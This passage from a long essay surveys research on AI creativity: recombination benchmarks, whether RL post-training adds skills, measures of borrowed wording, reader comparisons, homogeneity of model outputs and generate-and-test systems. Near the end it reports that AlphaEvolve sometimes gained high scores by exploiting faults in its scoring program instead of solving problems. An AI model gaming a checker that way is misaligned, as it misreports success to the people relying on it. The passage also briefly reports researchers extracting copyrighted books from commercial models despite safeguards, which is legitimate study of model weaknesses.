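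Multi-token training removes the shortcut by making the model predict several tokens without seeing the correct ones before them. In the "teacherless" version, the model predicts the whole answer at once. Nagarajan and colleagues added this to the ordinary training of Gemma, a model with two billion weights. Its score on the two combinational tasks rose nearly fivefold, and it copied much less. They also tried a text diffusion model, which starts with all positions blank and fills them in over several rounds. It scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. Teacherless training helped small models much less, and sometimes not at all.

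A model's answers normally vary because it picks each token partly at random. The researchers also tested another source of variety, *seed-conditioning*, in which every training example begins with a meaningless string of random characters and the user later supplies new strings to get new answers. Models trained this way gave varied answers even when they always picked the most likely token. Without the strings, the larger model scored almost nothing because it kept repeating itself. The string may let the model settle on one answer at the start instead of keeping many possible answers open as it chooses each word, but the researchers say they don't understand why arbitrary strings work so well.

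These results reveal a weakness in one way of training, but they don't set a limit on what language models can do. The models were small, and Nagarajan's team expects the gap to shrink with more training data. The team also didn't test models that write out intermediate steps. A current model can write "punchline: sneakers" in its notes before it composes the question, and that order should be easier to learn. The researchers doubt this solves the problem in general, because a model can't write out every candidate when there are very many. They also say their tasks capture only some of the skills that creativity needs.

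### Combining facts and combining code

The KOMBINE test uses real things instead of symbols, and people scored below nearly every model on it. Schapiro and colleagues drew pairs of well-known things at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One task asks for a chain of true statements that connects the two. To get from radio to the Milky Way, one model wrote that radio aired the song "Vincent", the song is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, van Gogh painted *The Starry Night*, and the painting's swirls depict the Milky Way. A chain with a false link scores zero. A true chain scores higher if its steps join things with very different meanings and if other test-takers didn't give similar answers.

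| Task | What a valid answer needs | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A chain of true statements from one thing to the other | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | Two chains of true statements with matching relations | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | A shared description that fits both things | 43.4% | 12.8% |

The percentages are average shares of valid answers. Blending was hardest for the models because they often failed to find what the two things being blended had in common. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which is true of bread but not of photosynthesis. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only leading model to find a valid description of both, in which an activating agent makes inert substance rise into a structured, energy-rich product. When models found a valid description, they went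 on to invent a coherent concept 97.1% of the time. Most of the difficulty here lay in seeing how two things could go together, whereas remix theorists tend to describe combining as a single operation.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Making a chain such as the one from radio to the Milky Way requires a lot of facts, and models can draw on far more facts than most people can. The 75 people were adults recruited online, and the researchers say that scientists and artists might do better. Language models also judged the answers. Even when all three judges of the analogies and blends agreed, their judgment matched a person's only 75% of the time.

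People and models also drew on different material. The people used more everyday objects and feelings, and often connected them through movement. The models used more names of famous people and places, and connected them with phrases like "wrote" and "studied by". The researchers suggest, but did not test, that lack of experience may explain the models' trouble with blending, because brain studies have linked mental imagery to combining concepts.

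In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of judging answers by using computer programs, which either pass a set of tests or fail. For the combinational part of their benchmark, they had a language model merge code from different fields, such as data processing and network analysis. They ran each merged program to check that it worked, then had the model describe a problem that the program would solve. This gave them 1,308 problems with known solutions.

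The exploratory part has 551 problems. One model solves a problem, and another bans a technique that the solution used. For example, if the first solution sorts a list with a built-in command, the next can't use that command. Bans accumulate until the solver fails. A program's score is its quality multiplied by its novelty, so a broken program scores zero even if it is original. Quality means passing the tests, and novelty means distance from the original pieces of code or, in the exploratory part, from a solution written without the bans.

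Wang and colleagues report that larger models were much better at combination but improved much less at exploration. In one family of models, the larger ones wrote correct programs more often, but their programs were no more novel, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest that a larger model stores more patterns, which helps it connect distant fields, but is also more likely to produce the usual solution. Letting a model reason before it answered helped with exploration but made almost no difference to combination.

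The finding about scale depends partly on whether one measures gains in points or as ratios. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.168 on combination and 0.0146 on exploration, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.509 and 0.168. The stronger model gained more points on combination, but its score was only three times as high there and more than eleven times as high on exploration. These two models come from different families, so they don't refute the finding, but they make it less clear-cut. It is also debatable how much the combinational problems test combining ideas, because the model that wrote each problem supplied the unfamiliar pairing, and the description already specifies what to build.

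### Whether further training adds new skills

The post-training that rewards correct answers is a form of *reinforcement learning*, which works by repeated trial and error. Some recent studies suggest that it adds new skills, so a model can go beyond what it learned by imitation. Others suggest that it only makes the model find its existing good answers more often, which would mean the model learned all its abilities from earlier work.

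Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, on physics and mathematics problems. Some of the improvement came from finishing answers within a length limit, and some from being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points, after allowing for problems that only the starting model solved. Of the 144 physics problems that only the further-trained model solved, 3.5% held up when Yang ran the models again or read the answers.

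Changing a small share of a model's tokens can also produce most of the improvement from further training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose score on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever it differed from the original's, which happened about 4% of the time. This hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering about nine tenths of the gain. Making the original model start with "Alright" recovered about a third.

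Changing a few tokens can still make a big difference, since each one affects everything the model writes afterwards. The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the original model's. But reinforcement learning also reduced variety. In sixteen answers to a problem, the original model used 15.6 different openings on average, and the trained model used 3.2. With 256 tries per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. A model that usually takes the same good approach does well with one try but is less likely to find a rare solution when given hundreds of tries.

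The best evidence that models can learn new skills comes from experiments in which researchers control what the model already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate operations on strings of letters. For example, if one operation reverses a string and another doubles every letter, applying them in that order to "cat" gives "tac" and then "ttaacc". After reinforcement learning on problems that needed two operations, the model could handle pairs it had never practised and also longer chains. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had no such effect. In an early summary of the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single operations made the model better at those operations but didn't teach it to combine them.

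In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The harder problems took too many steps to fit within the model's length limit, so solving them required shortcuts. During reinforcement learning, the model developed new strategies, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and reused these shortcuts on other problems.

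Before this training, the model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems, even with 1,024 tries at each, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 tries. The shortcuts consist entirely of old steps, so a remix theorist could fairly call them recombination, but before the training the model could not in practice solve these problems by recombining the same steps.

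Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model to imitate its own successful answers. It improved faster at first, then stopped improving and produced many invalid shortcuts. A successful answer can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies it along with the good ones. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that turn up more often in failures. Both methods tried many new combinations but differed in which ones they kept. The researchers found similar shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits.

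Other studies differ on how readily models learn to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that training on two-part problems raised the score of a model with four billion weights on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had all the separate skills did not get better at combining them through reinforcement learning unless it had first seen some worked examples. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning strengthened individual mathematical skills but left models scoring near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

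*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the model can already carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete one. If it does both, training makes complete solutions more common. If it knows the steps but rarely combines them, training can teach it to do so, provided it produces a few complete solutions that earn a reward. If it lacks some of the steps, they probably have to be taught first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some had mastered every step but didn't improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of instruction in combining the steps fixed this.

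Reinforcement learning can therefore add new combinations, but only if the model first happens to produce a successful attempt and the training process can recognise it. Most of these experiments used fairly small models, and nearly all used problems whose answers software can check. Training a model to write novels would require some other way to identify which unusual attempts to reinforce.

### Measuring borrowed wording

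In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's ordinary writing comes from earlier text, which tests of ability don't show. They did this by trying to rebuild new texts from pieces of old ones. Their basic measure, *L-uniqueness*, is the share of words in a text that are not part of any sequence of *L* or more words that also appears in a large reference collection.

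Take the ten-word sentence "The moon was full and the teapot began to sing". Suppose the collection contains "the moon was full and the" and "began to sing", but no other sequence of three or more words from the sentence. When *L* is 5, the first phrase covers six words. The phrase "began to sing" is too short to count, so four words remain and the L-uniqueness is 4/10, or 0.4. When *L* is 3, both phrases count and only "teapot" remains, so the L-uniqueness is 0.1. When *L* is 7, neither phrase is long enough to count, so it is 1.

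The *Creativity Index* adds up L-uniqueness over a range of lengths, so it depends less on the choice of any single length. For lengths of 5, 6 and 7, the teapot sentence scores 0.4 + 0.4 + 1, or 1.8. Lu and colleagues compared texts against a collection of 900 million web documents. For human texts that were already online, they removed any document that copied or quoted the text, since otherwise every word would have counted as borrowed.

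"AI as Humanity's Salieri" compared language models with professional writers and famous speakers, scoring each text higher the less of it matched existing text on the web. The models were given the first sentence of a human text and asked to continue it. The human texts scored 66.2% higher on average, with a gap of 52.2% for novels, 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%, so the models' lower scores were not simply the result of expressing unusual content in common phrases.

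Matching more than half of a model's text also took fewer documents, an average of 13 compared with 41 for a human text. A model's text was therefore more likely to resemble a few existing ones. This doesn't prove that the model copied those 13 documents, because the same phrases may appear in many others.

Training on people's preferences lowered the index by another 30.1%, compared with the same models before that training. With paraphrases included, the index fell only 8.9%, so the training seems to have narrowed the models' wording more than their content. Lu and colleagues suspect the models settled on a style that people like. Something similar may explain why Zhang's trained model started so many answers the same way, although that model was rewarded for correct answers.

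The main comparison used older models such as GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA 2, and current models may do better or worse. The method is also hard to apply to newer models, because a phrase can look original just because its source is missing from the reference collection. GPT-4 was trained on text up to two years newer than the collection, so the researchers compared its writing with text from three other models instead. Human novels scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4's continuations, but a language model's writing naturally looks unoriginal when it is compared with text from other language models.

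The index measures novelty, not value, so shuffling the words of the teapot sentence into nonsense would probably raise its score. Among published books, *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, but the scores don't measure which novel is better. Like other measures of wording, the index also misses most borrowed plots, such as the one *West Side Story* takes from *Romeo and Juliet*.

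Lu and colleagues compare language models to DJs, who blend existing tracks, and accomplished authors to composers, who write original music. Remix theorists would reject this contrast because they consider composers remixers too and count the best DJs as creative. The study's measurements don't depend on the comparison. They show that the older models reused more wording than accomplished writers did, though the human texts also contained a good deal of wording found elsewhere.

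### Copied books and borrowed ideas

Twain's fifty-word limit on human memory does not apply to language models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models, even though developers try to prevent such copying. Earlier work found that an openly available model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized some books so thoroughly that long parts were easy to extract.

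The researchers set out to extract these passages, so the result doesn't show how often models copy when someone asks for an original story. But it does show that models can retain passages of text as well as general patterns. This makes it harder to credit a model with a good line, because someone must first check that the line wasn't copied, and the companies that train the leading models keep some of their training data private.

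AI companies defend their use of copyrighted books partly by arguing that training is transformative because it gives the material a new purpose or meaning. A model may transform most of what it learns from and still contain some books nearly word for word, so this legal defence could apply to its usual output but not to those books.

Borrowed ideas are harder to find than borrowed sentences because a model can describe an old method in new words. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, two 2025 studies, by Gupta and Pruthi and by Beel and colleagues, reported that research ideas from language models tend to be rephrased versions of existing ones. An author who proposes such an idea without naming the source may not know that it came from earlier work.

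Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. Schapiro and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 by Si and colleagues, which found that language models' research ideas tended to be more novel than people's but less practical. Nagarajan and colleagues present this as an open dispute.

Both sides could be partly right. A reviewer who hasn't seen an obscure paper will consider its idea new, and a model that has read the paper can supply that idea. Ideas borrowed from work that few reviewers know would then get the highest novelty ratings. A fair comparison would require searching equally hard for the sources of human and AI proposals, since people also forget where they got an idea, or never knew that someone else had it first.

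## Human and machine work compared: quality and variety

Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), a program built on recombination, was already fooling trained musicians in the 1990s. Its author, the composer David Cope, had got stuck on an opera commissioned in the early 1980s. He put off the work by writing EMI to compose in his own style, hoping its attempts would provoke him into writing something better. According to Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, the opera took about two days once the program was ready, but it premiered eight years after the commission. Cope also realized from EMI's output how much he had borrowed. He heard the composer György Ligeti in it instead of himself, so he changed his style.

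The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Sounds Like Bach*, sums up EMI's method as "chop up" and "reassemble". EMI found recurring structures in a composer's pieces and arranged them in new ways. Two rules kept the result coherent. Each voice had to flow much as it did in the originals, and each fragment had to come at a similar point in the piece. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece has to fit its neighbours and make sense in its part of the picture. The image models that gave trousers three legs followed something like the first rule but not the second.

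Hofstadter organised a test in which a pianist played a piece by Bach and two imitations, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson. The audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's. EMI did less well in Hofstadter's lectures, where usually about two thirds of the audience picked the genuine Bach. But when he lectured at the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook an EMI mazurka for Chopin. Each test used only a few short pieces, so the results don't show how good EMI's typical output was. To pass as Bach, EMI also only had to add to a style Bach had already worked out, which is exploratory creativity at most.

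Larson composed his piece and the program EMI assembled its own from fragments, yet the audience thought Larson's was the one written by a machine. A blind test therefore can't show whether people and programs use the same kind of process.

EMI's success disturbed Hofstadter, who feared that Chopin, music in general or the human mind must be shallower than he had thought. A less gloomy explanation is that much of the feeling was already in the fragments. If Chopin made a passage expressive and EMI kept enough of it, listeners were still responding to Chopin's choices in a new order. Hofstadter took some comfort in EMI's dependence on earlier composers, but he worried that human composers might also work mostly from stock phrases. Cope didn't share his distress. He told Garcia that creativity is simple, and that consciousness and intelligence are hard.

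### Blind comparisons of writing

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, compared writers with Master of Fine Arts degrees to three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without labels, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

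| Readers | Prompted AI, quality | Prompted AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.87 | 8.16 |
| 516 general readers | 1.82 | 1.06 | 5.42 | 16.65 |

The numbers are odds ratios, so a value above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passages and a value below 1 means they favoured the human ones. These ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. On quality, the trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's passage about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%.

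The trained writers strongly disliked what the models wrote from instructions alone, but narrowly preferred what a model wrote after being fine-tuned on one author's work. Fine-tuning seems to have removed the traits that mark AI prose. A commercial detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for only about a sixth of the link between sounding like AI and losing the comparison.

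This result supports the recombination argument, since the model improved by learning from more of one person's earlier work. But the human competitors were imitating Han Kang, and nobody compared the model's writing with her own. The instructions also specified the content in detail, so neither side had to decide what was worth writing about. The general readers hardly agreed about quality (agreement score about 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so their 70% doesn't reflect a shared standard.

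Ordinary readers also liked AI stories in *Bot or not*, a preprint by researchers at Villanova University. Each of 1,498 adults read one story, and the AI story scored higher than the human one for quality and for how absorbing it was. Another 905 adults read both kinds and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. Those who said they knew a lot about AI guessed somewhat better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

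The version published in 2026 used six stories, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). People wrote three of them, and AI produced the other three from those originals. A large number of readers can show which of the six stories people prefer, but six stories are too few to represent fiction. Because the AI started from human stories, it may also have skipped much of the work of finding a good plot.

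The fantasy author Mark Lawrence got a similar result from an informal quiz on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words each. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that his readers couldn't reliably identify the AI stories and preferred them to those by award-winning authors.

Experts often disagree with ordinary readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, by Porter and Machery, ordinary readers preferred AI poems even to Shakespeare's. In the other, critics ranked stories by the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. The paper attributes some of the conflict to readers' different priorities. One group, mostly ordinary readers, valued accessible and varied language. It is reasonable to prefer a poem one can follow, but a preference formed in a single quick reading is poor evidence of whether the poem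 rewards rereading.

Length may matter too. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) gave keen readers human and AI translations of an 8,000-word book excerpt. When reading closely, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons, or 68%. When reading for immersion, 19 of 30 preferred it, which is too few to rule out chance. Translators don't invent the plot, so this isn't a direct test of storytelling, but it suggests that a good 450-word passage is weak evidence about a whole book.

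Books with signs of AI generation sold less than others in Chakrabarty's study of more than 14,000 self-published titles, which Holloway mentions in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*. The difference may not be entirely due to the writing, because people who use AI to publish quickly may also spend less on editing and advertising.

AI can therefore match human creativity in the first sense, producing a single work as good as a person's, if the work is a short prose passage and the person is a trained but not famous writer. The models in Chakrabarty's study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. These studies don't show how AI pictures or music compare with people's.

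### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists have long measured *divergent thinking*, the ability to produce many different ideas, with short tests. One asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a brick. Another, the divergent association task, asks for ten words that are as different from one another as possible. Software represents each word as a list of numbers based on how people use it, then scores the distances between the words. "Cat, tax, volcano" would score much higher than "cat, dog, hamster". Doshi and Hauser (2024) used this task in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*.

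A study in *Scientific Reports* found that AI matched the average person on creativity tests but fell short of the best performers, according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*. It is unclear how much either finding matters.

The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment who scored high on the word test also wrote better stories when they had no help. But a test that works for people may not work for programs. A few lines of code could search a dictionary for ten words very distant in meaning and outscore almost everyone, though the same code couldn't write a story. People who do well on the test presumably have other abilities that help them write, and there is no reason to assume that a program with the same score has them too.

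The word test also doesn't measure whether an idea is good. Ten words picked at random from a dictionary would probably score quite well. KOMBINE is stricter because its chains must be true, but it doesn't require anyone to develop an idea over months or abandon one that isn't working. Such tests usually score one person or model at a time, so they may not reveal whether every model gives similar answers.

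### What changes when readers know

Readers rate the same text lower if they think AI wrote it. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read text written by ChatGPT, and the researchers varied what they said about its author. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when people thought AI was involved, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, mainly because the work seemed less authentic. The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the text as a collaboration. They also tried stories about aliens, animals and robots, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

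The Villanova researchers also varied the labels, some of which were false. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that readers gave their highest ratings to AI stories that they believed a person had written, which suggests that they liked the AI's writing despite disliking the idea of it.

*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable penalty for the AI label. Its readers gave stories an average of 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named AI and 4.37 when there was no label. The average with the AI label was about 4% below the average with the human label, not far from the 6.2% in the larger project. With only about 250 readers, the study could easily have missed a penalty of that size. The low score for unlabelled stories is harder to explain, but it may also be due to chance.

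Lower ratings don't necessarily change what people do. The economist Martin Abel gave 654 people the start of a story labelled as human or AI work and asked how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to read the rest. They rated the AI-labelled story lower but spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

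AI judges have the same bias. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that people preferred text labeled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points, while AI models preferred it by 34.3 points. Researchers who use language models to grade creative work, as many now do, therefore need to hide the author from the models too.

The penalty is not evidence that AI writes worse, because only the label changes and the text stays the same. We should use the unlabelled results to compare the quality of single works. Readers may still reasonably care about the label, because who wrote something may matter in itself. Cope had encountered the problem by 2005, when he deleted EMI's database of music, arguing that critics undervalued its pieces because the program could produce them endlessly.

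### Better stories, less variety

Cope's critics had a point about supply, at least if the pieces were much alike. Doshi and Hauser tested whether AI help makes writers' stories less varied. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no help, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and the last could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

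Access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness meant roughly how suitable and publishable a story was. Access to one idea helped less. Writers with low scores on the word test gained most, with rises of 10.7% in novelty and 11.5% in usefulness. This put their stories on a par with those of the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

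But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 points with five. These increases are small on that scale, but they equal about a tenth of the 8.1-point range that the unaided stories covered.

Every story in a set can improve while the set gets less varied. In an invented example, four people each write one story alone and then another with help from AI, and readers rate each story out of ten.

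| Writer | Plot without AI | Rating | Plot with AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A lighthouse keeper's secret | 5 | A treasure map | 7 |
| Ben | A talking dog | 4 | A treasure map | 6 |
| Chloe | A failed bank robbery | 6 | A treasure map | 7 |
| Dev | A haunted lift | 3 | A haunted lift | 5 |

All four stories get better, and the average rises from 4.5 to 6.25. To measure variety, we can use the *effective number* of plots:

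*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of stories with plot *i*. Four equally common plots give *N* = 4. When three quarters of the stories share one plot and a quarter have another, *N* falls to about 1.75. Yet Ana, Ben and Chloe would each get a lower rating if they went back to their own plots. People who read all four stories lose out, as does anyone who only likes stories about dogs. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off.

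In the real experiment, the stories probably converged because writers stuck close to the ideas they received. Their stories were about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were. But all the ideas came from GPT-4, and no group got ideas from a person. The stories might also have converged if a single human editor had supplied all the ideas, so the experiment can't show how much of the convergence depended on the source being AI.

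Consulting different models may not add much variety. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to a wide range of language models. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's answers were, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the structure of the answers.

### Time is a river

Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models have become an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

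Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked the claim with 15 newer models. They found one dominant comparison and many rare ones, with no second group of similar size. The river appeared in 80.5% of the models' 750 answers. In 2,150 answers shared by Jiang's team, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

This correction hardly makes the models look more original. Most of the rare metaphors came from answers that offered several. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, about the same as for the three treasure maps and the haunted lift. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tried, so the models would look more original on most other topics.

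Their more important criticism is about what counts as "similar". Jiang's team scored pairs of answers by how close they were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum, and treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. The team's baseline was answers to unrelated questions, which typically score about 0.1. But any two sensible metaphors about time share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same question typically scored about 0.7 even when their ideas were different, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. In one test, 61% of Jiang's pairs did, so there is still some convergence to explain, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

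Jiang's team also didn't ask any people for metaphors. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and many might do so if asked for a metaphor on the spot. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected AI had written most of them. Researchers may find it increasingly hard to measure how varied people's writing is when they don't use AI.

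Wenger and Kenett compared models with people, so the criticism doesn't apply to their result. The evidence that models are less varied than people is therefore stronger for standard creativity tests than for open-ended requests like the one about time.

### Asking for something different

Users can get more variety by changing the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to a plain request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery worked best. This raised the score from 13.8 to 44.8 on one measure of how many different ways the answers varied.

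The ideas changed much less than the wording. Among answers with a clear main idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective requests. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

*IDEAFix* (2026) found much the same in models' solutions to design problems. Better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas still resembled one another, since a prompt for an unusual answer can lead every model to the same one. Most of the ideas involved digital technology.

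Some repetition is easier to fix. Language models tend to reuse the same character names, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) tested several ways to stop them. Three readers, one of them an author of the paper, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method produced each story. They showed no significant preference for the original stories over those from the paper's main method, so more varied names didn't noticeably make the stories worse. But changing the names in a story doesn't necessarily change its plot.

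### Where the sameness comes from

Many researchers blame post-training for the similarity of models' answers, since rewarding the answers that people like could teach a model to give everyone the same pleasant answer. The lower Creativity Index that Lu and colleagues measured after preference training gives this some support. But Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the problem starts earlier. They examined four models at successive stages of post-training. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, *instruction tuning*, in which a model learns from examples of requests and suitable answers. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, made them only slightly more similar.

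To see whether instruction tuning causes the sameness or reveals it, the researchers trained a base model, which had only been pre-trained, on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor but didn't mention the test topics. The model still came to use certain metaphors more than others for most of the topics, presumably because of what it had learned in pre-training.

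They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common comparison for that topic, the comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers. When it used the sixth most common, the comparison appeared in at most 12%. After they added a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the model continued to write about rivers. It adopted the sandwich comparison only after the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

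Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training alone may not fix homogeneity. They also report that the comparisons the models used most weren't simply the most frequent ones in the pre-training text, and they don't yet know what else explains the pattern.

Recombination does not have to produce sameness. People recombine too, and their answers varied more than the models' did in Wenger and Kenett's tests. EMI produced music as different as Bach's and Scott Joplin's because Cope gave it different composers to work from. The result depends on the source material and how a person or program chooses from it. The leading models learn from much the same text, have learned to choose in similar ways, and receive similar short requests from millions of people.

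If that is the cause, giving models different material should help more than asking them to be original. Chakrabarty's fine-tuned models are a promising example. Each was trained on a single author's work, and nearly all traces of the usual AI style disappeared. The study compared passages in pairs, so it doesn't show whether a set of passages from 30 such models would be as varied as a set from 30 people. Even if it were, much of the variety would come from the 30 authors whose work the models were trained on.

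It therefore looks much harder for current models to match the variety and influence of a whole human culture's work than to write one good passage. Users could supply some of the missing variety by bringing their own notes, obsessions and half-finished drafts to a model. That might produce a rich culture of work made with AI, but it wouldn't show that the models could have produced one without the users' material.

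## Choosing among combinations: the evidence from mathematics

Readers disagree so much about stories that it is hard to tell how well a model chooses among the ones it could write. Mathematics is a clearer test because a proof either establishes its conclusion or doesn't. In a 1908 lecture, Henri Poincaré said that anybody can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but nearly all of them are worthless. He described invention as making the few useful ones without wasting time on the rest. He thought the best combinations often join distant fields, but that most combinations of distant things are useless too.

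Poincaré drew on his own experience. Around 1880, as he stepped onto a bus during a geological excursion, he suddenly saw that a set of transformations he had been using was the same as one from non-Euclidean geometry. He hadn't been thinking about mathematics. He concluded that an unconscious part of the mind tries a great many combinations, and that only the promising ones reach consciousness, selected by the mathematician's sense of beauty.

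This is one man's memory of events nearly thirty years earlier, so it is weak evidence about how minds work. But it separates two kinds of selection: using taste to pick the combinations that deserve a closer look, and checking whether they are right, which Poincaré did afterwards at his desk. He admitted that taste can mislead. When a sudden idea of his turned out to be false, it would usually have been elegant if true. A machine with poor taste might make up for it by checking far more combinations than a person could.

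### Propose, check, repeat

Computer scientists call this approach *generate-and-test*. In its current form, people write a program that scores any proposed solution. A language model proposes many solutions, and the scoring program throws out those that don't work and ranks the rest. The model is then given the best ones and asked to improve on them, and the cycle repeats. Unlike reinforcement learning, this needn't change the model's weights, because the progress comes from a growing stock of good attempts. Even if only one proposal in 100,000 is an improvement, a program that checks a million, far more than a person could read, will find about ten.

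The first well-known example was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2023. One of its problems generalises the card game Set. Each card has four features with three possible values each, which makes 81 cards. Players look for three cards on which every feature is either all the same or all different. The largest collection with no such trio has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, cards, and the largest known collection without such a trio had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. The language model wrote short programs that determined which card to add next, and the scoring program counted the cards in each resulting collection.

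FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), uses stronger models and rewrites much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. But when the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems, it sometimes got high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring program instead of solving the problem.

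These systems work best when a score can rise a little at a time. A collection of 500 cards scores higher than one of 496, but half a proof may score nothing. Later systems therefore keep more than scores. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents (copies of a model that work on their own) that carries partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. After 15 rounds without internet access, the team produced a 22-page draft on a famous geometry problem. The draft had the same central structure as a proof that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had already announced.

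### Erdős's question

OpenAI's proof came from a single request and concerns a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight pairs, while a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12.

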